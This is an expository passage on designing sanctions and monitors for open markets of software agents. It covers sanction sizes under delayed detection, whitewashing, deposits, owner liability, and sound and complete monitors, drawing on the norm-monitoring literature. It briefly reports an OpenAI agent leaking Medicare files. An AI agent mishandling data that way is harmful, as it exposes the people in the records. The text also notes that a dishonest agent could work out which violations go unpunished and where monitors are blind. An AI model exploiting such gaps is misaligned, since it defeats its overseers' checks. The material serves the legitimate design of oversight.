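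An agent may discount a sanction because it expects to be gone before the sanction arrives. This can justify a discount of 10 per cent a week, which would be absurdly high for interest alone. If one seller in ten leaves the market each week and can't be reached afterwards, even a perfectly patient owner should use a δ of 0.9.

Delay raises the required sanction much more if the violation can continue. Suppose A sells a new file every week for five weeks before a single audit, which has one chance in four of exposing the whole series. The five gains of 10 are worth about 41 at the start, because the later ones count for less. To outweigh them, S must be 41 / (0.25 × 0.59), or about 277. That is nearly seven times the sanction needed for one violation discovered immediately.

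If the operator charges the 277 as a single penalty for the whole series, a seller that has already sold one file has no reason to stop, because the next four sales add nothing to the penalty. The operator can avoid this by fining each sale separately and adding interest for its age. The fines are then 68 for the oldest sale, 61, 55 and 49 for the next three, and 44 for the most recent. The total is still 277, but each sale now increases what the seller owes.

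Monitors also make mistakes, largely because they observe so little. Suppose the operator wrongly sanctions a compliant seller with probability *f*. Violating the norm then raises the chance of a sanction only from *f* to *p*, so *p* − *f* replaces *p* in the condition. With an *f* of 0.05, the single late-discovered violation requires a sanction of about 85 instead of 68.

| What the operator faces | Sanction needed |
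|---|---|
| One violation, found at once | 40 |
| One violation, found after five weeks | 68 |
| The same, when 5 per cent of compliant sellers are also sanctioned | 85 |
| A violation every week for five weeks, then one audit | 277 |
| The same, with the 5 per cent error | 347 |

If *f* is as large as *p*, no sanction deters anybody, however large. Errors drive away honest sellers long before *f* gets that high. With a sanction of 85, an honest seller expects to lose about 2.5 per job to mistaken sanctions, so any job that earns it less than that isn't worth taking.

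Delaying a sanction to check the facts can therefore be worthwhile. Suppose that one more week of checking would prevent all wrongful sanctions without letting any violators go. The sanction would arrive in week six, but the operator could lower it from 85 to about 75. A second week of checking would raise it to about 84, barely less than with no checking, and a third would push it above 85. OpenAI's explanation for its 29 days is reasonable in principle, but checking the facts doesn't justify an open-ended delay.

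### What the condition takes for granted

The arithmetic assumes that the agent, or the owner who configures it, knows *p*, *S* and *d* at least roughly and acts on expected losses. Whether language models do this has to be tested by experiment, and a violation caused by a bug involves no such calculation. The OpenAI agent was trying to look up answers, and its gain from the Medicare files is hard to express in money, so a fine could have worked only by making the company more careful.

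The condition also assumes that the agent neither likes nor dislikes risk. Becker shows that for an offender that likes risk, raising the probability of punishment deters more than raising the punishment by the same percentage, while the reverse holds for one that dislikes risk. He cites two studies of American crime in the 1960s in which probability usually had the larger effect. That evidence is about human robbers and burglars, so we can infer little from it about the firms that own selling agents.

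Another assumption is that A keeps the 10 even if the operator catches it. If the operator can take back the 10, that amount counts towards S, and the additional fine can be 10 smaller.

An operator often won't know what a violation is worth to the violator, but it may have a better idea of the harm. Friedman (1981), a paper on how large punishments should be, quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's rule that a penalty should equal the social cost of the act divided by the probability that the penalty will be imposed. If A's leak costs B's customers 100, the penalty comes to 400 instead of 40, before any allowance for delay. The harm-based figure is safer when the gain is uncertain, but sellers may be unable to pay it, and it makes every wrongful sanction ten times as serious.

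### Why the sanction can't simply grow

Becker concluded from his model that if only the product of the chance of capture and the severity of punishment matters, a society saves money by catching very few offenders and punishing them very harshly, because police and courts are expensive. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture.

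An operator of an open system can't copy them, because the sanction S has a ceiling. A suspension or a bad rating doesn't affect a seller that has left the market, and a fine can take only what the seller left behind. If its account holds 50, a fine of 277 takes only 50. If the seller can return under a new name, no sanction on the old name can hurt it more than starting again would.

Software lowers the ceiling on a sanction further because it is easy to copy. A's owner could run the same program under a hundred accounts. Suspending one would cut the owner's business by only 1 per cent, and under graduated sanctions each account would get its own first warning. Late detection makes this worse, since all hundred can break the norm before the first audit finds one of them.

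Suppose the ceiling on S is 50. To deter a single violation worth 10, the operator must catch 20 per cent of such violations if it discovers them at once, and 34 per cent if discovery takes five weeks. It can't deter the five-week series even if the audit is certain to expose the sales, because A gains 41 and risks a loss worth only about 30 at the start. To deter A, the operator would have to audit at least every three weeks if its audits caught every offender, and every week if they caught a quarter of them. Once S has reached its ceiling, the operator can strengthen deterrence only by catching more violations or catching them sooner.

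Alechina and colleagues remove the delay entirely. They expect that fines may be impossible to levy where agents can leave and rejoin under another identity, so their design doesn't use them. Instead, somebody checks a post before it appears, and the system discards it if it breaks a norm. An offender loses only the benefit of posting. If an honest post is worth 1 to its author and a forbidden one 2, the system has to check half of all posts to remove the temptation. If a forbidden post is worth 11, it has to check about 91 per cent.

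### Whitewashing and the price that newcomers pay

*Whitewashing* is leaving a system and returning under a new identity to escape a bad record or a sanction. The obvious defence is to distrust every newcomer, and *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies the drawbacks of doing so.

In their 1999 draft, Friedman and Resnick describe a game that pairs players at random in each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get 0. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, while the victim loses 1. Cheating therefore earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. After each round, a share α of the players leave for good and an equal number of new ones replace them, so 1 − α acts as a discount factor. Everyone can see the full record attached to every name.

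If names are permanent, a mild rule keeps almost everyone honest. Each player cooperates with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round, and cheats them. If players can change names at will, this rule fails, because a player can cheat, take a new name and receive the cooperation given to newcomers. The players could in theory prevent this by threatening that a single act of cheating will make everybody cheat forever, but then one malicious player or one mistaken keystroke would end cooperation for the whole community.

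Friedman and Resnick call a more robust convention *paying your dues*. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to accept this. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the population is large and mistakes are rare, established players need to cheat in about 58 per cent of their meetings with newcomers. A player that cheats and comes back under a new name can then expect to lose what it gained.

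The dues deter established players from cheating, but they also fall on genuine newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. The average payoff drops from 1 to 1 − α / (2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. This is about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave and 0.89 if a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better. The loss grows with turnover, which is a problem for a market meant to attract many new sellers.

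Dues of this kind were already in use at the time. A seller on eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but send them immediately to a buyer with a good record. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send first.

In the data-cleaning market, new sellers might have to do their first jobs at half price. In this model, that is more efficient than starting them on small jobs at full price, which an operator might think kinder. Half price moves money from the new seller to the client, whereas a small job makes both miss the benefit of a large one. But the model leaves out harm to third parties, and the people in B's records would have good reason to prefer that new sellers start with small jobs.

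Charging an entry fee for each name is a more open way of collecting dues. Friedman and Resnick object that a fee hurts some players more than others. In their example, a unit of money is worth 1 to a poor player and 0.01 to a wealthy one. Cheating once brings a gain of 1, so the fee must be at least 100 to deter a wealthy player from cheating and then buying a new name. But a tenth of the players leave each round, so a poor player's entire stay is worth only about 10. A fee large enough to deter the wealthy therefore shuts out the poor, and the best compromise will often exclude some honest players while failing to deter the richest cheats.

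### Deposits and delayed payment

A deposit is easier on honest newcomers than a fee, because they get it back. It also deals directly with agents that leave or have empty accounts, since the operator already holds the money when A receives B's file.

The size of the deposit needed depends on why A's owner discounts the future. If δ is 0.9 because a tenth of sellers disappears every week, a deposit of 40 will deter the single violation even with a five-week delay, provided that honest sellers who leave can still collect their deposits after the five weeks. A violator that disappears still forfeits the deposit. If δ is 0.9 because the owner prefers money now, the operator can pay interest at the owner's discount rate. The 40 then grows to 68 by the fifth week, which is the sanction that the condition requires. For the five-week series of sales, the initial deposit would have to be about 164.

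An established firm may hardly miss 164, but a new one may not have it. Another drawback, which Friedman and Resnick mention, is that somebody has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit. They doubted that people on the internet would trust a central authority to do so. An entry fee requires no such decision. The marketplace's operator could decide, but if it kept the forfeited money, it would earn 40 from each finding of guilt, and sellers would be right to worry about that. The operator would do better to pay the money to the injured client or leave it with a third party.

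The operator can also build up a deposit from A's earnings by holding back the payment for each job until the next audit. A new seller needs no capital for this, but it has to wait five weeks for its first income while paying for its computers. The amount at stake is also limited to what the seller has earned. If a job pays 30 and the owner discounts at 0.9 a week, losing the payment after five weeks deters only violations worth up to 4.4. That may be enough to discourage lateness, but not the sale of a file worth 10 to a broker. A seller with a job every week soon has five payments outstanding, or 150, and so has far more to lose, but a whitewasher would cheat on its first job, when only 30 is at stake. A client with sensitive records therefore has a reason to ask new sellers for a cash deposit and to accept delayed payment from established ones.

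### Identities that last

Friedman and Resnick preferred another solution, in which players can commit to keeping one name without revealing who they are. An intermediary gives each person at most one *once-in-a-lifetime* identifier for each *arena*, such as a single market or a group of related forums. People can still join under ordinary names, but nobody has reason to trust them, and in equilibrium nobody uses one. The mild rule of punishing a cheat for one round then works again. Newcomers owe no dues, and the scheme shuts out neither rich nor poor.

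The intermediary doesn't need to know who uses which name. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography, a technique called *blind signatures*, with envelopes and carbon paper:

1. The player writes a new name on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. The intermediary checks the signature and makes sure that she hasn't asked for a name in this arena before.
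3. It signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet inside.
4. The player takes out the sheet and shows it to others as proof that her new name is the only one of its kind she has.

The intermediary could still guess which player has which name by watching which new name appears soon after it signs an envelope, so players should wait a random time before using their new names. A determined cheat could also borrow other people's real identities to collect several names.

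Ford and Strauss (2008) similarly argue that online accountability usually fails because people can throw away their identities, not because of anonymity itself. They propose the *pseudonym party*, an event that people attend in person so that each gets exactly one online persona.

A program can't attend a party, and limiting each program to one name would do little because its owner can copy it at will. For software agents, the lasting identity has to belong to the owner, and all the owner's programs would trade under it. A suspension would then stop all hundred copies of A at once. An owner could still get around this by registering a hundred companies, so the scheme depends on how well it checks who counts as a separate owner.

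Privacy depends on how many markets a name covers. A single name for every data market would make it hard for a banned seller to start again elsewhere, but it would also let rivals piece together which clients a firm serves and how busy it is. The main danger for newcomers is that a mistake in their first week stays on their record permanently. But punishment doesn't have to last as long as the name does. One round of retaliation is enough in Friedman and Resnick's model, and an operator could similarly let old violations lapse.

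### Making the owner pay

The remaining option is to hold the agent's owner liable. A's owner can't escape a fine by closing the account, emptying it or starting another copy, and the ceiling on S rises to whatever the owner possesses. But the operator has to know who the owner is, and blind signatures hide that even from the intermediary. A market can let sellers stay anonymous if they leave a deposit, or let them keep their capital if they give their names. A new firm with little money and nothing to hide would probably give its name, while a seller with a good reason for secrecy might prefer the deposit.

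Liability also needs a court or regulator that can reach the owner, who may be in another country. Since the Medicare case, Australia has been trying to provide one. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the new regulator could impose significant penalties on AI companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The review behind the plans also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed did harm that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent.

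This offence targets the model's developer. In the Medicare case OpenAI both built the model and ran the agent, but A's owner may well have bought its model from somebody else. Unless a rule covers both developer and owner, it would miss either careless instructions from the owner or faults in the model. The "reasonable steps" test protects careful companies from wrongful sanctions but lengthens the delay, because an investigator has to find out what the company did beforehand as well as what its agent did. Strict liability, under which the owner pays whether or not it was careful, would be quicker and harsher, and small newcomers would probably need insurance before they could take part.

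Owners can often shorten the delay themselves, because they hold their agents' logs and may be the first to learn of a violation, but they need a reason to report it. Suppose the sanction is 68 and the operator has a one-in-four chance of detecting the violation itself after five weeks. An owner that keeps quiet expects to lose 10 in present value, so it will not report the violation if it would then face the full 68. A penalty just under 10 for prompt reports would give the owner a reason to report and still take away nearly all that it gained. Waiving the penalty entirely would be a mistake, because an owner could then break the norm, report itself and keep the money.

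Australia intends to do something similar. Head Topics reports that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, though the deadline wasn't yet clear. It also matters when the clock starts. If it starts at the violation, a company in OpenAI's position, which learns of a breach after 54 days, may already have missed the deadline and have nothing to gain by reporting. A company could avoid reporting altogether by never examining its logs if the clock starts only when it discovers the breach. That second rule can work only if companies also have a duty to look for breaches, with audits frequent enough to find them while whoever is responsible can still be sanctioned.

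## What can a monitor conclude when it sees only part of what happens?

The operator can examine only what left a trace, however often it audits seller A. If A sells a copy of B's file through a private channel, the log has no `PassedOn` entry, so a query for leaks finds nothing and Fornara and Colombetti's model eventually lists A's duty as fulfilled.

Both results depend on the *closed-world assumption*, a database convention that treats anything not on record as not having happened. The assumption works when recording an act is what carries it out. Money moves through the market only when the operator's software enters a transfer, so a missing entry means that nobody paid. But copying a file needs no entry, so a missing `PassedOn` shows only that nobody recorded A passing the file on.

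For the duty to delete, the same assumption causes the opposite error. If A deletes its copy in time but the notice never reaches the log, the query lists A as a violator. This is a *false alarm*, or false positive, because the monitor reports a violation that did not occur. Failing to report an actual violation, such as the unrecorded sale, is a *missed violation*, or false negative.

A monitor can avoid both mistakes if it is also allowed to answer "unknown". Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, define its verdicts like this:

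| What the monitor saw | Verdict on a ban | Verdict on a duty |
|---|---|---|
| The act in question | violated | fulfilled |
| Everything, and the act did not occur | fulfilled | violated |
| Only part of what happened, without the act | unknown | unknown |

Here, "everything" means that the monitor has to know what every agent did at that moment. With a partial view, the operator can therefore catch a seller that breaks the data ban but can never confirm that a seller has obeyed it. The reverse holds for the duty to delete, where the operator can confirm that a seller deleted the data but can never prove that it didn't. Before fining sellers for late deletion, the operator has to make sure that it would have seen the deletion, for instance by having sellers delete files with a tool that logs each deletion automatically.

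### What a monitor can tell apart

A monitor that is good enough for one norm may be useless for another. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) formalizes this by calling a complete course of events a *run* and defining a norm as the set of acceptable runs. When a run occurs, a monitor returns the set of runs it cannot rule out. An ideal monitor always returns only the actual run, while a blind one always returns every run.

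The monitor detects a violation if every run in its set breaks the norm, and compliance if every run obeys it. If the set is mixed, it can conclude neither. Suppose that only three things can happen to B's file after A returns it, and that the operator's one monitor scans the market's own channels:

| What A does | What the monitor considers possible | Verdict on the data ban |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes its copy | A deletes it, or sells it privately | undecided |
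| Sends the file to a broker through the market | A sends it through the market | violation |
| Sells the file privately | A deletes it, or sells it privately | undecided |

A monitor is *sound* for a norm if every violation it reports really occurred, and *complete* if it reports every violation that occurs. Bulling and colleagues call it *sufficient* if it is both. The channel monitor is sound but incomplete, because it misses the private sale.

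Soundness follows if the monitor never rules out what really happened. The actual run is then always in its set, so if every run in the set breaks the norm, the actual one does too. False alarms arise only when a monitor excludes the truth, as a noisy camera does when it registers something that never took place. (In their paper, Bulling and colleagues call a false alarm a false *negative*, the reverse of common usage.)

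### Adding monitors

One way to catch missed violations is to add a monitor that can distinguish runs that look the same to the existing one. B could plant a decoy in its file, an invented customer whose address B controls. If a broker writes to that address, somebody has passed the file on. If B gives each seller a different decoy, B also knows which seller did it.

Bulling and colleagues combine monitors by keeping only the runs consistent with every monitor's output. After a private sale, the channel monitor's output is consistent with A having deleted the file or sold it privately. The decoy's output is consistent with A having sold it privately or sent it through the market. Only the private sale is consistent with both, so the two monitors together detect it. If brokers always wrote to every address at once, the absence of a message to the decoy would also clear A. In practice a broker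 may remove the decoy or wait for months, so the absence of a message proves little.

Monitors can together detect violations that none of them could establish alone. In an example from Bulling and colleagues, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the cars must never be on the narrow stretch together. Each of three monitors looks for one kind of violation: the car from the left enters while the car from the right is still waiting, when the car from the right is already on the narrow stretch, or at the same time as the car from the right. No monitor can establish a violation alone, because it cannot distinguish the violation it looks for from the harmless case in which the car from the left never enters. Combined, the monitors detect every violation and raise no false alarms.

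A monitor that answers one yes-or-no question sorts runs into at most two classes, and *n* such monitors sort them into at most 2^n, so a few simple monitors can distinguish many kinds of runs. But Bulling and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set of monitors is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for such problems can take exponentially longer as the system and the norm grow.

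Monitors also cost money. Criado and Such point out that traffic authorities install only a few speed radars because each one is expensive to set up and maintain. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* (Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi) studies where to place monitors when each has a price and the budget is limited. *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems* (Criado) describes a monitor that itself selects which resources to deploy. The data market has a more basic difficulty, because the most informative place for a monitor is A's own disk, and A's owner can refuse to have one there.

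### Replacing the norm with one that can be checked

If better monitors aren't available, the operator can change the norm they check. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to find the closest norm that a given monitor can check perfectly. In its example, the speed limit on a road is 60 miles per hour and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. Suppose the only camera can detect whether a car is going faster than 70, but can't distinguish 60 from 70. Under the original limit, the operator can tell that a driver at 80 broke the norm, but not whether anyone else did. The closest norm the camera can check forbids driving faster than 70. Drivers at 70 then go unpunished, but nobody who kept to the original limit gets a fine.

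The general method takes a norm with a trigger, a forbidden or required condition and a deadline, and rewrites each part so that any doubt favours the agent:

| Part of the norm | In a ban | In a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | applies only if the trigger has certainly occurred | the same |
| Condition | forbids only what certainly counts as the forbidden act | accepts anything that might count as the required act |
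| Deadline | lifts the ban as soon as the deadline may have come | finds a breach only once the deadline has certainly come |

Alechina and colleagues prove that no other norm the monitor can check misses fewer violations than this version without also convicting an agent that obeyed the original. Finding this version can take exponential time, but the designer has to do it only once for each norm and monitor.

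A norm that a monitor can check can still be a poor substitute for the one it replaces. Alechina and colleagues mention a university that wants lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily judge whether the feedback is good, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. A lecturer could pass that test with a page of stock phrases.

In the marketplace, the checkable version of the data ban would cover files sent through the market's channels and files whose decoys turn up elsewhere. A duty to send a deletion notice within the hour isn't an approximation of the duty to delete in this sense, because a seller that deletes its copy but forgets the notice breaks the new norm without breaking the old one. The notice would be an additional duty, so the operator would have to announce it before fining anyone for neglecting it.

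Alechina and colleagues want agents to know which norms are in force, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. However, a dishonest seller can use the same information to work out which violations will go unpunished. It would be safer for the operator to keep the original ban in force and use the checkable version only for automatic fines. The operator could then still act if a broker later admitted to buying B's file from A. Some norms also aren't the operator's to change. Criado and Such object that markets such as eBay can't adapt trading laws to what their monitors can see.

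### Working out what nobody saw

Criado and Such infer the actions a monitor misses from the situation before and after them, without changing the norm or the monitor. In their example, three robots move between six offices, a to f. Cameras cover only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f. A norm forbids a robot from moving into an office that another robot occupies when the move begins.

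In the first round, a camera sees robot 1 go from a to b. Robot 2 goes from d to a and robot 3 goes from e to a, both unseen. In the second round, cameras see robot 1 go from b to c and robot 3 go from a to b. A monitor that relies only on the moves it saw finds no violation in the first round. Criado and Such's full method proceeds as follows:

1. The monitor starts from the known positions: robot 1 in a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e.
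2. It adds the effects of the move it saw. Robot 1 went to b, so it ended the first round there.
3. It uses the second round to learn more about the end of the first. Robot 3 left a in the second round, so it must have been in a when the first round ended.
4. For each unseen robot, it lists the moves that fit both the start and the end of the round. From e, robot 3 could have gone to a, d or f, but only a fits. From d, robot 2 could have gone to a or e.
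5. It assembles these moves into complete accounts of the round and discards any that are inconsistent. Two accounts remain, one with robot 2 going to a and one with it going to e. Robot 3 goes to a in both, so the monitor records that move as certain.
6. It checks the enlarged record against the norm. Robot 1 was in a when the round began, so robot 3 broke the norm by going there.

The number of possible accounts of what happened grows rapidly with the number of agents. Criado and Such therefore offer an approximate method that considers each robot separately. Whenever only one move is possible for a robot, the monitor records that move, updates the positions and checks again, until it finds no more such moves.

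The approximate method also checks whether every action an agent could have taken was forbidden. Offices a and e both contained a robot when the round began, so robot 2 broke the norm whichever way it went. Criado and Such call such a violation *discovered*, whereas robot 3's violation is *identified* because the monitor knows which action robot 3 took.

The finding against robot 2 depends on the assumption that robots must move in every round. In a later version of the article, Criado and Such explain that designers can also let agents stand still. If robot 2 might have stayed in d without the monitor knowing, the monitor can't conclude that the robot did anything wrong. If robot 2 had to move, it had no lawful move. Criado and Such don't try to decide whether an agent is responsible for a violation, and they suggest that cases like this can reveal a badly designed norm.

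The same reasoning could reveal a leak in the marketplace. Suppose only A and B had the file, and then seller C, to whom B never released it, submits a bid that quotes fifty of B's records. If A is the only possible source, A broke the ban. But B may have emailed C a sample, or somebody may have broken into A's server. If the operator admits either possibility, it can't conclude that A broke the ban.

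### How well does reconstruction work?

Criado and Such tested their methods in simulated buildings with 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots, which chose their moves at random. Each simulation lasted 100 steps, and they ran it 100 times. With the approximate method, the monitor found more violations than it did from the camera images alone:

| Share of corridors with cameras | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
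|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found by cameras alone | 11% | 31% | 55% | 78% |
| Violations identified by reconstruction | 14% | 40% | 71% | 91% |
| Further violations discovered by reconstruction | 9% | 12% | 10% | 4% |

Criado and Such could run the full method only in small buildings, with up to ten offices and five robots, where it did about as well as the approximate method. With cameras in 40 per cent of the corridors, the full method found 68 per cent of violations and the approximate method 67 per cent, while the cameras alone found 32 per cent. Without cameras, neither method found any violations.

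Further tests used randomly generated worlds with several bans and duties and up to 500 agents. The approximate method's advantage over direct observation shrank as agents had more actions to choose from. With two possible actions, it identified 93 per cent of violations, compared with 53 per cent for direct observation. With 128, the figures were 39 and 31 per cent. This is discouraging for an open market, where an agent may have thousands of possible actions and its owner can quickly add more.

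Reconstruction produces no false alarms as long as its assumptions hold. The monitor must know which agents are present, what each of them can do, and what each action requires and changes. The method also assumes that each agent takes one action at a time, that an action always has the same effect, and that only the agents change the world. In the random worlds, the monitor could also always see which agents had done nothing. An operator that doesn't know how its sellers work can't supply a complete list of their possible actions, and an action missing from the list can lead the monitor to convict an innocent seller. The simulated robots also didn't try to avoid the cameras, but a seller with a stolen file surely would.

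### How much does one flag prove?

These methods either prove a conclusion or reach none. Many practical monitors instead raise a *flag*, a warning that a violation is more likely but not proven. For example, a program might flag a job because the seller's outgoing traffic rose sharply just after the seller received the file.

Suppose that 2 per cent of jobs involve a violation, and that the monitor flags 80 per cent of violations and 5 per cent of clean jobs. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would typically produce these results:

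| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Clean job | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Of the 650 flagged jobs, only 160 involve a violation, so a flag means about a 25 per cent chance that the seller broke the norm. The monitor is 16 times as likely to flag a violation as a clean job, but clean jobs are 49 times as common as violations. The absence of a flag lowers the chance of a violation from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Under the closed-world assumption, the operator would treat that 0.4 per cent as zero and overlook 40 violations.

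The chance that a flagged job involved a violation depends heavily on how common violations are. If a fifth of all jobs involved one, the chance would be 80 per cent with the same monitor. The operator can't work out how common violations are from the number of flags unless it already knows the monitor's error rates, so it needs to audit a random sample of jobs thoroughly.

If the operator adds a second monitor with the same error rates, and the two make mistakes independently, the second will flag 128 of the 160 violations and about 25 of the 490 clean jobs that the first flagged. A job that both monitors flag therefore has about an 84 per cent chance of being a violation.

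Two flags from the same source don't have this effect. If the second monitor only repeats what the first one reported, the chance stays at 25 per cent. Partial overlap also greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose that half of the first monitor's false alarms come from corrupted log entries that mislead both monitors, and that the monitors are otherwise independent. Two flags then raise the chance to only about one in three. Operators should be wary of this when they use language models as judges, because two copies of one model that read the same log are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

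### When observers disagree

A combined monitor can keep only the runs that fit every monitor's report, which works as long as no monitor is mistaken. Suppose A's log shows that the copy was deleted at half past eleven, but the company that hosts A's server reports that the file was still there at three. No run fits both reports, so the combined monitor has none left. Reports that disagree can still be combined using probabilities. If one of the two independent monitors flags a job and the other does not, the chance of a violation is about 6 per cent.

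An operator can prevent some disputes by settling in advance whose evidence counts. In a framework that Sanjay Modgil and colleagues published in 2009, observers report what happened, monitors compare the reports with the norms, and managers respond to the result. The participants agree beforehand which observable facts count as a violation and which observers they trust to report them. In A's case, the hosting company would report when the file disappeared, a monitor would compare that time with the deadline, and a manager would decide about the fine. The operator could replace an unreliable observer without rewriting the norms. But the framework relies on accurate observers, so it isn't enough when two trusted observers contradict each other.

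Aspassia Daskalopulu and colleagues proposed an arbitrator for such cases in 2002, in work on electronic contracts. The arbitrator gathers evidence and weighs it with *subjective logic*, Audun Jøsang's method for reasoning about uncertain reports. Subjective logic expresses an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A claim with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1, so the arbitrator can distinguish it from a claim with strong evidence on both sides.

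If two independent sources have opinions (b1, d1, u1) and (b2, d2, u2), the combined opinion is:

```
k           = u1 + u2 − u1 × u2
belief      = (b1 × u2 + b2 × u1) / k
disbelief   = (d1 × u2 + d2 × u1) / k
uncertainty = (u1 × u2) / k
```

Take the claim that A deleted its copy by noon. The arbitrator might first discount A's log because A has an interest in the outcome, moving half of its weight to uncertainty:

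| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's log at face value | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A's log, discounted by half | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hosting company's report | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Discounted log and report combined | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The arbitrator would lean towards finding a violation but remain quite unsure. If it had fully trusted A's log, belief would have been about 0.59 and disbelief 0.27, and it would have leaned towards A. The outcome therefore depends on how much the arbitrator trusts each source, which the formula can't determine. The formula also counts the same evidence twice if the hosting company took its times from A's log. It assumes that observers make only honest mistakes, so the arbitrator needs other safeguards against deliberate false reports.

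### How much proof does each sanction need?

A 25 per cent chance of a violation is a good reason to ask A a question and a bad reason to expel it. The operator can set a standard of proof for each response by comparing two quantities: the harm *H* of using it against an innocent seller, and the benefit *G* of using it against a guilty one. If the chance of a violation is *p*, the response does more good than harm when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means:

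```
p > H / (H + G)
```

The figures in this table are invented, and the benefit of each response is what it adds to the responses above it:

| Response | Harm if A is innocent | Benefit if A is guilty | Chance of violation needed | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask A for an account | 1 | 19 | 5% | one flag (25%) |
| Withhold new files for two days | 20 | 80 | 20% | one flag (25%) |
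| Fine A | 75 | 25 | 75% | two independent flags (84%) |
| Expel A | 950 | 50 | 95% | three independent flags (99%) |

The operator can withhold files on weak evidence because it can release them as soon as A has explained itself. An expelled firm, by contrast, may lose clients that it never regains. Wrongful fines weaken deterrence as well as taking money from sellers who broke no rule. An operator that can refund fines quickly and correct a seller's public record can impose them on somewhat weaker evidence.

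The flags in the table must all concern the same job. At a 5 per cent error rate, a seller with a hundred clean jobs can expect about five false flags. Suspending sellers at their third flag would therefore remove the busiest honest sellers first. Under graduated sanctions, the operator should count the violations it has established, not the flags.

Sometimes the monitor can be sure that an agent broke a norm without knowing which one, as with robot 2. Criado and Such suggest that a system that presumes innocence should assume the least serious of the possible violations. They also think a discovered violation could justify banning the agent, stopping it or watching it closely. Watching the agent closely seems reasonable even if the list of possible actions may be incomplete, but banning it requires much more confidence in that list.

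A monitor with a partial view is most useful for choosing which jobs to audit. If the operator thoroughly audits the 650 flagged jobs, which are 6.5 per cent of all jobs, it can find up to 160 of the 200 violations. It also has to audit some unflagged jobs at random to find any of the other 40.

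## Who watches and reports when there is no central authority?

Up to now the operator has carried out those audits, but an open system may have no operator, or one without the resources to check thousands of agents. The only other possible monitors are the agents themselves, and they have little reason to volunteer.

Suppose that a hundred firms use the marketplace, that exposing a seller who leaks data is worth 1 to each of them, and that an investigation costs 5. If somebody investigates, the firms gain 100 in total. But a firm that investigates alone pays 5 to gain 1, and it would gain the same 1 if another firm investigated instead. Punishment has a similar problem. If B refuses to hire A again, every client benefits from the deterrent, but B loses a cheap supplier and risks a bad rating in return.

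Game theorists call this a *second-order dilemma*. Agents may each prefer to leave enforcement to others, even though all of them would be better off if everybody obeyed the norm. Bystanders have the least reason to act. *The Evolution of Norms* uses the term "social norm" for rules that include sanctions by third parties, who were not hurt by the violation but can punish the violator. Seller C is such a third party, since it has no file at stake and only notices what A did.

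### Punishing those who don't punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated the problem with 20 agents. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt his two models and ran them for far longer than the computers of 1986 allowed. In each round, every agent has one chance to break a norm, and the possible acts have these effects:

| Act | Effect on the agent that does it | Effect on others |
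|---|---|---|
| Break the norm | +3 | −1 for each of the other 19 |
| Punish a violator | −2 | −9 for the violator |
| Punish an agent that ignored a violation | −2 | −9 for that agent |

If all twenty agents break the norm, each gains 3 and loses 19, so all of them would do better if everyone complied. Each time an agent could break the norm, the program draws a number *S* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any given other agent will see the violation. An agent's *boldness* is the highest *S* at which it will break the norm. Its *vengefulness* is the probability that it punishes a violation it has seen. After every four rounds, the program makes two copies of each of the most successful agents, drops the least successful and occasionally changes a trait at random.

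In Axelrod's simpler model, agents can punish only violators. Vengeful agents tend to do worse because punishing lowers their score by 2, so they die out, and bold agents then prosper. His five runs of 100 generations ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm would collapse in the long run. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, which lets agents also punish anyone who sees a violation and ignores it. The norm took hold in all five of his runs. Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but when they let the simulations continue, the norm usually collapsed.

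The payoffs explain the collapse. A violation puts an agent 4 ahead of the others, because it gains 3 and they lose 1 each. If everybody punishes whatever they see, the violator loses 9 × 19 × *S* on average, or 171*S*, while each of the others loses 2*S* by punishing it. Punishment therefore sets the violator back by 169*S* relative to the others, and breaking the norm is worthwhile only if *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent. The few violations that still occur are unlikely to be seen, and so is an agent's failure to punish them. An agent that ignores a violation expects to lose 9 × 18 × *S*. If *S* is below about 1.2 per cent, this is less than the 2 it would lose by punishing. Forgiving agents therefore become more common, and boldness eventually becomes an advantage again.

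If violations stop, vengefulness no longer affects any agent's score. It can then drift downwards by chance, and few agents may be willing to punish the next violation.

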